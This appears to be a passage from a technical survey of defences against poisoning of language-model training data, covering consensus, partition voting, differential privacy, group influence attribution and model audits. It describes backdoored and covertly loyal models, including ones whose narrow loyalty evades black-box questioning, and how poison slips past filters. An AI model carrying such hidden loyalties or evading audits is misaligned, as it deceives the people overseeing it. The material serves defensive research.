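In one experiment, two sources taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One source also contained number lists from a teacher model that preferred pandas, and the other had lists from a teacher model that preferred eagles. With the base-relative rule, the final student kept the joke in 86% of its answers, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. In another experiment, four models learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also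 trained on bad medical advice. The final students classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2 to 4 of 80 medical answers. The result held even when three of the four models had trained on the bad advice, because a single model that lacks a change can block it.

The minimum rule can also block useful skills. When only three of four sources taught the joke, the rule eliminated it from all 128 test answers. Requiring only three of the models to agree restored it in 104. But with the same threshold in the medical experiment, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one badly trained model to 13 with two and 36 with three. The threshold has to be higher than the number of sources that share any unwanted behavior and no higher than the number that teach the useful skill, and whoever sets it has to guess both numbers.

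Consensus also depends on the sources being independent. An attacker who supplies data under several names can create the agreement that the method relies on. Narang and colleagues haven't tested the method against sources that adapt their data to a known rule. The team with 50,000 pairs got them all from one supplier, so it has only one source. If it has records of who wrote what, it could treat each of the supplier's contractors as a source, but a dishonest supplier could falsify those records.

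### A vote with a guarantee

Unlike these methods, partition aggregation guarantees that a given number of poisoned documents will fail. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into many parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on the answer. A hash function, which computes a number from the content of an example, determines which part the example goes into, so inserting a new example can't move any of the others. The method also sorts each part and fixes the random seeds so that an unchanged part always produces exactly the same model.

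An inserted document can then affect only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then $k$ inserted documents can't change the result as long as

$$n_1 - n_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

The guarantee applies however the documents are written, even if they seem harmless to a reader or a filter and even if the attacker knows about the defense. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it can also cover backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. Nobody has to know the trigger in advance, because the votes are available for each input when it arrives.

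In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. An answer is guaranteed against that many only if it leads by at least 501 votes. That takes about 500 models even if they all agree, so with 50,000 pairs, each model gets about 100. If the models split 60% to 30% between two answers, the lead is 30% of the votes, and the same guarantee takes about 1,670 models with about 30 pairs each. Altering an existing pair can count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered pair may end up in a different part.

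The method therefore works best for tasks that a model can learn from very little data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST (handwritten digits), but against only nine on CIFAR-10 (small photographs that are much harder to classify). A better voting scheme may not raise these numbers much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defense can tolerate, and argues that partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit if the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

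The guarantee does not protect against a supplier that poisons a large share of the pairs. If 40% of the pairs carry a sentiment, as in one Phantom Transfer experiment, each part of 100 pairs will contain about 40 poisoned ones. If one model can learn the sentiment from that mixture, most of the others will too, and the majority will vote for it.

### Attempts to make it practical for language models

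Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tried almost exactly the division the team would need. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. The models then voted on which of about 150 software tools was right for each request. For at least half of the test requests, an attacker would have to poison 249 or more examples to change the result, which is almost the highest number possible with 500 votes.

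Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, because each was trained on so little data. But getting an answer from all of them took 150 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. Together, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much accuracy is lost by dividing the data.

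The team could avoid the slow answers by using the 500 models only once, to answer a set of trusted questions, and then training a single model on those answers. If the guarantee covered every answer, up to 249 inserted pairs could not have changed the final model either. Ghitu and Wicker didn't try this.

Longer answers are harder to protect because the models vote on every token, and one changed token can alter everything after it. With 20 models trained on preference data, the guarantee covered an average of six tokens from the start of an answer against one poisoned example, and half a token against nine. A weaker guarantee, that the models won't produce a particular harmful text, covered about 20 tokens against one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens against nine examples. But the auditor has to specify that text in advance, which requires knowing the attacker's goal.

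Voting may work better in practice than the guarantee implies. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen company, politician or topic after a trigger. In the most successful case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% of the time when 20 models voted. The guarantee didn't cover these results, because every part of the data contained poison. The attack may have worked less often because a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples, and each voting model had only a twentieth of them. It may also be because each voting model trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000, and so learned less overall.

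The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one document can fully control a model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many changes each model can withstand. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, models trained on 10 parts with this calculation tolerated 26.5% more changes than models trained on 1,000 parts without it. If something similar worked for language models, the team could train on parts of 5,000 pairs instead of 100. But so far the result applies to attackers who change labels but can't add documents, and the exact calculation is for idealized, infinitely wide networks.

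### Why differential privacy gives little protection from a group

Differential privacy, which was developed to protect personal information, limits the effect of any single document without dividing the data. A training method is differentially private, with parameter $\varepsilon$, if adding, removing or changing one document can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Practical methods usually also allow a tiny additional change in probability. The standard method caps each example's effect on every weight update and then adds random noise.

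For one document the guarantee can be strong. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$, so an outcome that had a one-in-a-million chance without the document has at most a 1.11-in-a-million chance with it. But changing $k$ documents means applying the limit $k$ times, as Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) show in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, which gives

$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon}\times e^{\varepsilon}\times\cdots\times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k\text{ times}} = e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

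For 250 documents the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The one-in-a-million outcome could be certain without violating the guarantee. To keep the factor to 2, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.003.

Real language models are far from that. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained with differential privacy. Its $\varepsilon$ is 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the factor for 250 poisoned sequences is $e^{500}$. Even this much privacy reduced the model's performance to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

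An attack can fail even when the guarantee is meaningless. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to classify film reviews. Some of the roughly 67,000 training examples contained a rare trigger word and a false label. The table shows the attack success rate with ordinary training and with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Differentially private training |
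|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

The defense stopped the attack almost completely, even though its guarantee for 67 examples is a factor of $e^{67}$, which is too large to rule anything out. It also lowered accuracy on clean reviews by nearly six percentage points. Waheed and colleagues think the cap and the noise suppress a few unusual examples but not a large group that all push the model in the same direction. If so, differential privacy is poorly suited to stopping poisoning by harmless documents. Each document already has such a small effect that the cap may hardly change it, and the noise tends to cancel over many updates while the documents' shared effect adds up.

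### How to divide the supplier's pairs

The right way to divide the 50,000 pairs depends on the comparison. STIFLE needs parts that cover different tasks, such as ten subjects with 5,000 pairs each. Random parts would all involve the same skills to about the same degree, so those skills would look as consistent as the trait. Consensus needs one part for each contributor. Partition aggregation needs many small parts, with each pair assigned based only on its own content.

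If the team has records of who wrote what, dividing the data by contributor is probably the best place to start. Training ten models on 5,000 pairs each processes no more data than training one model on all 50,000. The team could ask every model the same broad questions and look for one that answers differently from the rest. An honest contributor with unusual habits could also stand out, but the team would then have 5,000 pairs to examine instead of 50,000.

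Training on separate parts can also hide an attack, because some poison works only when mixed with clean data. To reduce this risk, the team could add the same trusted pairs to every part, in the same format as the contractors' work. These pairs would supply some of the missing contrast with clean data.

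## Tracing a behavior back to a group of documents

Suppose the team has trained a model on the supplier's 50,000 pairs and found that it recommends one company's products far too often. To find the pairs responsible, the team could remove a group of pairs, retrain the model and see whether the behavior goes away, but there are about $10^{1214}$ ways to choose 500 pairs from 50,000. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a pair, without retraining. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of the influences of its pairs. This works surprisingly well in some simple models, but it can fail badly when the pairs in a group all train the model to do the same thing.

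### From one example to a group

Let $J(\theta)$ be the total training error of a model with weights $\theta$, including any penalty on large weights, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimize it. Now give one example, whose own error is $\ell_k$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best weights $\theta(\epsilon)$ minimize $J + \epsilon\,\ell_k$, so the gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

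Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + g_k = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_k.$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the example's error at $\hat\theta$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, and it describes how sharply the total error rises as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon = -1$. If the weights kept moving at the same rate all the way there, they would shift by $H^{-1}g_k$, and any smooth quantity $f$ that depends on them would change by about

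$$I_k = \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} g_k.$$

For a group $S$, the same steps give

$$I_S = \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{k \in S} g_k = \sum_{k \in S} I_k.$$

The result is a sum because every term uses the same $H$. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation, and that the true effects of retraining needn't add up. The auditor computes $H$ on the whole dataset. Removing a large group leaves less data to constrain the weights, so they can move further than the sum predicts.

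### Ten identical examples

A model with a single weight shows how large the error can be. It predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, and its training data is ten copies of the same example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. With a ridge penalty of 1 (a penalty on the square of the weight), training minimizes

$$10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2,$$

which gives $\hat\theta = 10/11 \approx 0.909$. The Hessian is $10 + 1 = 11$, and each example's gradient is $-(1 - \hat\theta) = -1/11$. So the estimated effect of removing one example is to change the weight by $-1/121$, or about $-0.0083$, and the sum for all ten is a drop of 0.083. But with no examples left, the penalty pulls the weight to zero. The true drop is 0.909, which is 11 times as large.

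| Examples removed | Drop predicted by the sum | True drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| 9 | 0.074 | 0.409 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.909 |

The estimate is only 9% too low for a single example, but the error grows with the size of the group because the examples are redundant. Any one of them can produce much of the same effect as the others, so removing the last one causes more than half of the total drop.

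### How well sums rank groups

An auditor may not need the exact size of each group's effect, as long as the most important group ranks first. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* reports that summing the influences of a group's examples ranked groups well in logistic regressions on five datasets. For each dataset, the researchers built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups were random, but most consisted of similar examples, such as those with similar features or gradients. When the researchers retrained without each group in turn, the rank correlation between the summed influences and the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums usually had the right sign but were too small.

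Ranking groups well by summed influence depends on the sums being too small by a similar factor for every group, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose the one-weight model gains a second feature, with its own weight and the same penalty, and 100 new examples that have only that feature and are best fit by a weight of 20. An auditor wants to know which group's removal would most reduce the sum of the two weights. The summed influences predict a drop of 0.083 for the ten original examples and 0.098 for 50 of the new ones, so the new ones look slightly more important. The true drops are 0.909 and 0.194. Removing the ten original examples leaves none to support the first weight, but removing 50 of the new ones leaves 50 similar examples that keep the second weight almost unchanged.

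Poison for a backdoor may be more like the ten examples, because clean documents seldom contain the trigger and so do little to counteract changes to the relevant weights. Poison that spreads a general sentiment is more like the 50, since plenty of clean answers remain. If the analogy carries over to language models, a plain sum would understate the effect of a backdoor more than that of a general slant, and an auditor who ranked suspicious groups by their sums could investigate the wrong group first.

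A better estimate, known as a Newton step, subtracts the removed group's share of the Hessian, $H_S$, before computing the shift:

$$\Delta\theta = (H - H_S)^{-1} \sum_{k \in S} g_k.$$

The Newton step is exact when the error is quadratic, as it is here. The ten examples contribute 10 of the 11, so the shift is $(11-10)^{-1} \times (-10/11) \approx -0.909$. In the logistic regression experiments, the Newton step was also very close to the true effect for most of the groups. However, it requires a new matrix inverse for every group, which takes far too much computation for a large model and many suspect groups.

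### Correcting the sum

#### A second-order term in the weights

Influence functions follow a straight line from the current weights. The obvious improvement is to follow a curve. In the worked case, the exact drop is the sum of a series,

$$0.083 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \cdots\right) \approx 0.909,$$

and the plain influence is its first term. Keeping two terms gives 0.158, which is nearly twice as good but still a long way off.

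*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) derives a correction of this kind. Its version also raises the weight of the remaining examples to keep the total weight the same. This puts $1-p$ in the denominator, where $p$ is the share of the data removed, so the formula is undefined when the group is the entire dataset, as in the worked case. The extra term is zero when the group's average curvature matches that of the whole dataset, and it grows as the group becomes larger or more unusual.

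They tested the correction by retraining without groups that made up 1.6% to 60% of the data. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation with the true effects most when the group was large. It also helped with small groups if all their members showed the same digit. For a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the plain sum nor the corrected one correlated significantly with the effects measured by retraining.

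#### A pairwise term in the target

Heo and colleagues leave the estimated shift in the weights as it is and improve the second half of the calculation, which converts that shift into a change in $f$. Let $\delta$ be the estimated shift from removing the group, and let $H_f$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. Their estimate is

$$\nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_f\,\delta.$$

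Because $\delta$ is a sum over the examples in the group, the new term is a sum over pairs of examples, where each pair contributes $\kappa_{ij} = (H^{-1}g_i)^{\top} H_f\,(H^{-1}g_j)$. A pair contributes a lot if both examples shift the weights in similar directions and $f$ curves along them.

In the worked case, the quantity of interest was the weight itself, which is a linear target, so $H_f$ is zero, the pairwise term vanishes, and the estimate stays at 0.083. Suppose the auditor instead measures the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)^2$ on a test case identical to the training examples. Removing all ten examples raises this error from 0.004 to 0.5, an increase of 0.496. The plain influence estimate of the increase is 0.0075, and adding the pairwise term raises it to only 0.0109, because the shift used in both terms is 11 times too small. Using the Newton step's shift of $-0.909$ in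 the same formula gives $0.083 + 0.413 = 0.496$, which is exactly right. The pairwise term and the Newton step correct different errors, and here the error in the shift matters far more.

Heo and colleagues tested their method on real models, using six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image classifier. Each group was a random example and its nearest neighbors in the model's output, usually 400 examples in all, chosen to be difficult for a plain sum. They retrained without each of 50 groups to measure the true effect. The plain sum's rank correlation with that effect was strong in some combinations and close to zero in others. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in all six, by up to 0.67. Also adding Basu and colleagues' correction made almost no difference or made the results much worse. Heo and colleagues think the weights of a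 neural network don't respond smoothly enough to reweighting for a second-order expansion to be reliable.

#### Clusters and the curvature of the removed losses

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of sums, that opposing effects cancel. If 50 pairs each raise a behavior by 0.02 and another 50 each lower it by 0.02, their summed influence is zero, the same as for 100 irrelevant pairs. This matters when scoring contributors as a whole, because 4,500 honest pairs that push the other way could hide a contractor's 500 poisoned ones in the sum.

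Their method divides the group into clusters of examples with similar gradients and computes each cluster's shift separately. At this stage the shifts still add up to the old estimate. The method then gives every cluster a multiplier and chooses all the multipliers together, using an objective that subtracts the curvature of the removed examples' losses. This is the information that the plain sum ignores. In the worked case, the plain influence is the value of $\delta$ that minimizes

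$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 11\,\delta^2 + \tfrac{10}{11}\,\delta,$$

which is $-0.083$. The removed losses account for 10 of the 11, so the corrected objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(11-10)\,\delta^2 + \tfrac{10}{11}\,\delta,$$

and the answer is $-0.909$, the true drop. All ten gradients are identical, so one cluster is enough and the curvature does all the work. With millions of weights the method has a practical advantage over a full Newton step, because it has to solve for only a few multipliers.

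In the experiments, two clusters within the same group often affected different things. For handwritten digits, their effects on the ten classes were almost unrelated on average. Choi and colleagues also found that the plain sum tended to have a larger error when the members' influences varied more. An auditor can compute this variation without retraining and could use it to decide which sums not to trust.

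| Method | Models | Groups removed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*) | Logistic regression | 1,700 per dataset, mostly of similar examples | Retraining | Rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, but sizes too small |
| Second-order term in the weights (Basu and colleagues) | Logistic regression, small neural network | Random or from one class | Retraining | Better for logistic regression, not significant for the network |
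| Pairwise term in the target (Heo and colleagues) | Logistic regression, small networks, ResNet-9 | Near neighbors, usually 400 | Retraining | Rank correlation higher by up to 0.67 |
| Clusters and curvature (Choi and colleagues) | Logistic regression, small network, ResNet-9 | Random, 1% to 30% of the data | A stand-in for retraining | $R^2$ higher than the plain sum's with one cluster, and higher again with two: from 0.891 to 0.945 (logistic regression) and from 0.965 to 0.975 (ResNet-9) |

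The stand-in for retraining in the last row starts from the trained model and removes the group's losses, while penalizing changes to the model's outputs and weights. Earlier research found that influence estimates for neural networks match this procedure better than they match real retraining. The procedure is a reasonable way to check the mathematics, but an auditor wants to know what would have happened if the model had been retrained without the suspicious pairs. Random groups are also an easy case, because the plain sum already ranked them well and left little room for improvement.

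### Similar examples with different labels

The pairwise term also reveals when two examples strengthen each other. For a classifier with two classes, labeled 0 and 1, Heo and colleagues show that

$$\kappa_{ab} = (\sigma_a - y_a)(\sigma_b - y_b)\,\langle x_a, x_b\rangle,$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the predicted probability that example $a$ belongs to class 1, $y_a$ is its label, and $\langle x_a, x_b\rangle$ measures how similar the two inputs are, in a way that takes account of the curvature. Suppose two inputs are similar and the model gives both a probability of 0.6. If both have the label 1, the first two factors are $-0.4$ and $-0.4$, and their product is positive. Adding both examples then lowers the test error by less than the sum of their separate effects, because they teach the same thing. If one has the label 0, the factors are $-0.4$ and $0.6$, the product is negative, and the two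 together help more than the sum. They show the model where to draw the line between the classes. In the image experiments, the pairs with the lowest values were indeed lookalikes from different classes.

This may be related to homeopathic learning, in which clean data strengthens poison, since the clean and poisoned examples have similar prompts and different answers. The connection is an inference, because Heo and colleagues didn't study poison, and their formula describes small changes around a trained model, whereas clean data can turn a backdoor that never works into one that usually does. If it is right, the documents responsible for a backdoor include some that nobody poisoned. Removing the clean examples would also weaken the backdoor, so an accurate attribution method could give high scores to an honest contractor's pairs, and a high score wouldn't be evidence of intent.

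### Tests on language models

#### Choosing what to measure

Attribution starts from a behavior the auditor has already observed, which the auditor must express as a quantity $f$ with a gradient. The auditor can't use the percentage of answers that recommend the company, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change any answer. Auditors commonly use the model's loss on a typical bad answer instead.

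Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested how much this choice matters using a logistic regression small enough to compute the exact influences, so approximation error played no part. Replacing the loss with a different measure of the same prediction, or removing an example instead of giving it more weight, could change the ranking of the training examples considerably. Taking one training step gave a ranking almost unrelated to the one from letting the weights settle at a new optimum. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree even when both are accurate, because they measure different kinds of influence.

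The choice of measure also mattered in their tests on language models. A measure that matched the behavior of interest could identify training examples tied to that behavior which the usual loss obscured. This makes sense for a backdoor, because the loss on a whole response counts every word, and most of the words in a poisoned response may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

#### A million examples in an hour

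For a model with billions of weights, nobody can compute $H^{-1}$ exactly, and even storing one gradient per training example takes too much space. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made attribution practical for a full fine-tuning dataset. The method computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, and omits $H^{-1}$. An example's score is the similarity between its gradient and those of a set of bad answers. Scoring 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

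They tested the method on models that had learned to write insecure code and, as a result, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The target was a set of those harmful answers, and the candidates were 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

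Suppose 500 of the supplier's 50,000 pairs are poisoned, and the scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread. A cutoff that deletes 20% of the clean pairs would then catch roughly 380 of the poisoned ones at the Mistral figure and 160 at the Qwen figure. This is much better than the filters did on Phantom Transfer, but it loses a lot of clean data. The comparison also favors attribution, because insecure code is not harmless in content and a competent programmer can see what is wrong with it.

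Reddy and colleagues also applied the method to Tulu 3, a public dataset used to turn language models into assistants. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers and retrained. After that, an automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests succeeded up to 22% less often. The improvement appeared in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models and was larger than when a language model chose the examples to remove by reading them. Many of the removed examples looked innocent, such as arithmetic word problems and records of failed attempts to use a tool. No attacker had planted them, but they are similar to the documents this kind of audit is meant to find, which look fine but jointly make a model worse.

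#### Preferences carried by numbers

The hardest published test uses number lists from a teacher model that prefers a certain animal. Weckbecker and colleagues ran it on models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using three animals for each. Besides deleting high-scoring sequences or tokens, as described earlier, they divided the ranked sequences into tenths and trained a new student on each tenth. If the scores are right, the preference should be strongest in the student trained on the top tenth and weaken steadily with each lower tenth.

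The results were as uneven as those of deletion. In the Qwen model, the decline was almost steady for dogs, where the top 30% of the sequences conveyed the preference as strongly as the full dataset, but erratic for elephants. In the OLMo model, Weckbecker and colleagues learned almost nothing from the scores for whole sequences, except for dogs. For some animals in two of the models, the single tokens that scored as working against the preference conveyed it about as well as the highest-scoring ones, and the researchers don't know why.

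All the sequences in these experiments came from the biased teacher, so the task was to find the ones that had the strongest effect in a dataset that was poisoned throughout. A real audit might be easier in this respect, because the task would be to separate a biased contributor's lists from those of honest contributors.

The results also bear on whether $H^{-1}$ is worth computing. Reddy and colleagues did well without it because they only needed a ranking. In the number experiments, plain gradient similarity was the weakest approach and had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings, while a method that approximates $H^{-1}$ layer by layer was the most consistent. The difference may be that insecure code moves a model strongly enough in one direction for crude scores to detect it, while number lists do not. For harmless documents, an auditor would be wise to use the layer-by-layer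 approximation despite the extra computation.

#### Indirect evidence for grammar

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, although it involves no poison. They trained small language models (67 million parameters) on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and looked for the sentences that teach 15 points of grammar. For each point, they excluded sentences that directly illustrate it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. When they retrained without those sentences, accuracy on that point fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The drop was larger for all 15 points in all five models. Removing the sentences for one point hardly affected the others.

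The influential sentences tended to share some structure with the grammar they helped teach the models. They met some but not all of the conditions for a direct illustration more often than the random sentences did, by a median factor of 4.7. Shared vocabulary mattered less, and removing sentences chosen by vocabulary alone did less damage. So a simple ranking of single documents can sometimes find a group that jointly causes a behavior, even if it gives a poor estimate of the size of the group's effect. However, nobody had tried to hide these sentences, and the models were tiny by current standards.

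#### What remains untested

The evidence on group influence and the evidence on large models hardly overlap. Researchers have checked the corrected estimates against retraining, or its stand-in, in small classifiers, mostly with groups chosen at random or by similarity. In language models, they have removed the highest-scoring examples to see whether the behavior weakens, which tests the ranking but not the predicted size of the effect. An auditor examining a suspicious group in a model with billions of parameters would need both to be accurate. Choosing the highest-scoring examples also introduces a bias that random groups don't have. Some examples score high because their influence was overestimated, which likely inflates the group's total by an unknown amount, while redundancy among the examples biases the total downward.

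### Searching for the group

If influences simply added up, the auditor could find the most influential group by sorting the 50,000 pairs by score and taking the top 500. Basu and colleagues note that this is no longer the best choice once the effects of examples depend on each other. They used their corrected formula to choose groups from artificial data and got higher totals than by sorting. However, they measured those totals with the same formula, not by retraining.

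Heo and colleagues build a group one example at a time, updating the scores after each choice. They used this method to select training data for Llama-3.1-8B, picking about 13,500 useful examples from a pool of 270,000 for each of seven tasks. The average test score was 66.9, against 63.0 for a random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest plain influence. Sorting by plain influence tends to pick many near-copies of the same few examples.

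Someone choosing training data wants to avoid near-copies, but an auditor wants to find all of them. The pairwise term can help the auditor when the question is which examples to remove. Let $f$ be the model's loss on the unwanted answers, which the poison keeps low. Removing a poisoned pair raises $f$, and if $f$ curves upward, removing a second pair like it raises $f$ by more than that pair's individual score. A greedy search for the removals that raise $f$ most would therefore favor further copies of what it has already found. Nobody seems to have tried this on poison, and the first removals may have little effect. In the worked case, removing the first example lowers the weight by only 0.009 and removing the last lowers it by 0.5, so a search that stops after a few small changes would miss the group.

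Another approach is to rule documents out. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on tracing backdoors in code-completion models, describes a method called Poison Forensics. It clusters the training files by their estimated influence on the malicious output, discards the clusters that show no connection with it, and repeats the process on the remaining files. The paper also describes a method in which a language model judges whether a subset contains a responsible file and keeps narrowing the subset. This second method would be of little use against documents whose content is harmless, because the model judges only the text.

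Another option is to train a surrogate model that predicts, with little compute, the result of training on a given subset of the data. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) calls this datamodeling. The simplest surrogate gives each document a score and adds up the scores of the documents in the subset. The prediction is still a sum, but the scores come from real training runs with much of the data missing, so they reflect some of the redundancy. In the worked case, the best such surrogate for random subsets that keep each example with a probability of one half predicts a drop of 0.36 when all ten documents are removed. This is more than four times the influence estimate, but well under half of the true drop of 0.909. Estimating 50,000 separate scores also takes more training runs than a team with a limited budget can do.

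#### Grouping by source

The search becomes much easier if the auditor has a good reason to divide the data into particular groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* tests influence functions on about 393,000 sentence pairs written by paid contributors. The researchers summed the influences of each person's examples, and the sums had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the true effects of removing that person's work. How much someone had written didn't predict their influence. For the most prolific contributor, who wrote 35,000 examples, retraining confirmed the direction of the predicted effect.

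Ten contractors wrote the supplier's pairs in the earlier example. The team can retrain ten times, leaving out one contractor's pairs each time, so it hardly needs to estimate their influence. Influence scores are more useful if there are hundreds of contributors, or if the records are missing and the team has to group the pairs by template, subject or writing style.

Splitting the data arbitrarily can fail to reveal the source of a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor needs 500 poisoned pairs and the attacker supplied 2,000. The team splits the data into random halves and retrains without each half in turn. About 1,000 poisoned pairs remain both times, so the backdoor still works and neither half appears responsible. Leaving out one contractor at a time fails in the same way if two dishonest contractors each supply enough poison. To rule that out, the team would have to retrain without each possible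 pair of contractors, which takes 45 more runs for ten contractors.

### Confirming the result by retraining

A high score is only a reason to suspect a group. Dai and colleagues' experiment is a good model for checking that suspicion. They used one set of test questions to find the sentences and a different set to measure the effect of removing them. They also removed a matched random group for comparison, because losing any 60,000 sentences might do some harm. Each retrained model started from the same random weights as the original and saw the data in the same order, so neither factor could explain the difference.

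Suppose the team suspects one contractor's 5,000 pairs. It writes 400 new questions and finds that the trial model recommends the company in 30% of its answers. A model retrained without 5,000 random pairs from the other contractors does so in 28%, and one retrained without the suspected pairs does so in 12% (all figures are invented). The 16-percentage-point difference between the two retrained models is almost 6 standard errors, so the choice of questions can't explain it. The team should still repeat both runs with other random seeds, since results can vary a lot between training runs.

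If the behavior doesn't weaken, the suspect may still be responsible, because enough poison may remain elsewhere to sustain it. The team can then reverse the test by adding the suspect's pairs to data it trusts and checking whether the behavior appears. For comparison, it repeats this with an equal number of pairs from another contractor. The trusted data should have the same format as the suspect's pairs, in case the poison only works when the two contrast.

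## Testing the trained model and deciding what to remove

Tracing can start only once someone has noticed a behavior, and a team that has just finished a trial run on the supplier's pairs may not have noticed any. To look for one, the team can question the trial model or compare its activations and weights with those from before training. These tests do find planted traits, but they also flag clean models as suspicious, so their results mean little unless the team runs the same tests on a clean model.

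### Asking the model

Draganov and colleagues audited four student models that had been poisoned with Phantom Transfer to favor Ronald Reagan. They used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions the model being tested at length and another scores the conversations. On a 10-point scale for how much a model needs attention, the poisoned students scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4. Telling Petri to look for favoritism hardly helped distinguish them, as the students then scored between 4.0 and 6.4 and the unpoisoned model scored 4.5.

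They also asked direct questions, such as what the model's favorite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers were suspicious. In a third test they supplied the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it, which wasn't possible with the GPT students. The table shows how often GPT-5 judged the answers suspicious, for the plain attack and for the version in which mentions of Reagan trigger a preference for Catholicism.

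| Model | Plain attack, direct questions | Plain attack, supplied start | With trigger, direct questions | With trigger, supplied start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Even the 100% overstates what an auditor would learn. Depending on the student, the judge recognized steered sentiment in 0% to 60% of the direct-question tests and mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. For the students with a trigger, it never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The clean model's rate under direct questions was 30% in one set of tests and 10% in the other, so a 20-point gap may be chance. Gemma-3 was the control for all four students, so for the three students that are not Gemma-3, part of the difference may come from the model rather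 than the poison.

Questioning almost always fails when the behavior depends on a narrower condition. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to favor one politician, in harmful ways, only when a user's messages met a certain condition. The models favored the politician in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. Five fixed questioning techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the condition but not the politician. When the auditor knew the politician but not the condition, the best technique detected the loyalty 17% of the time.

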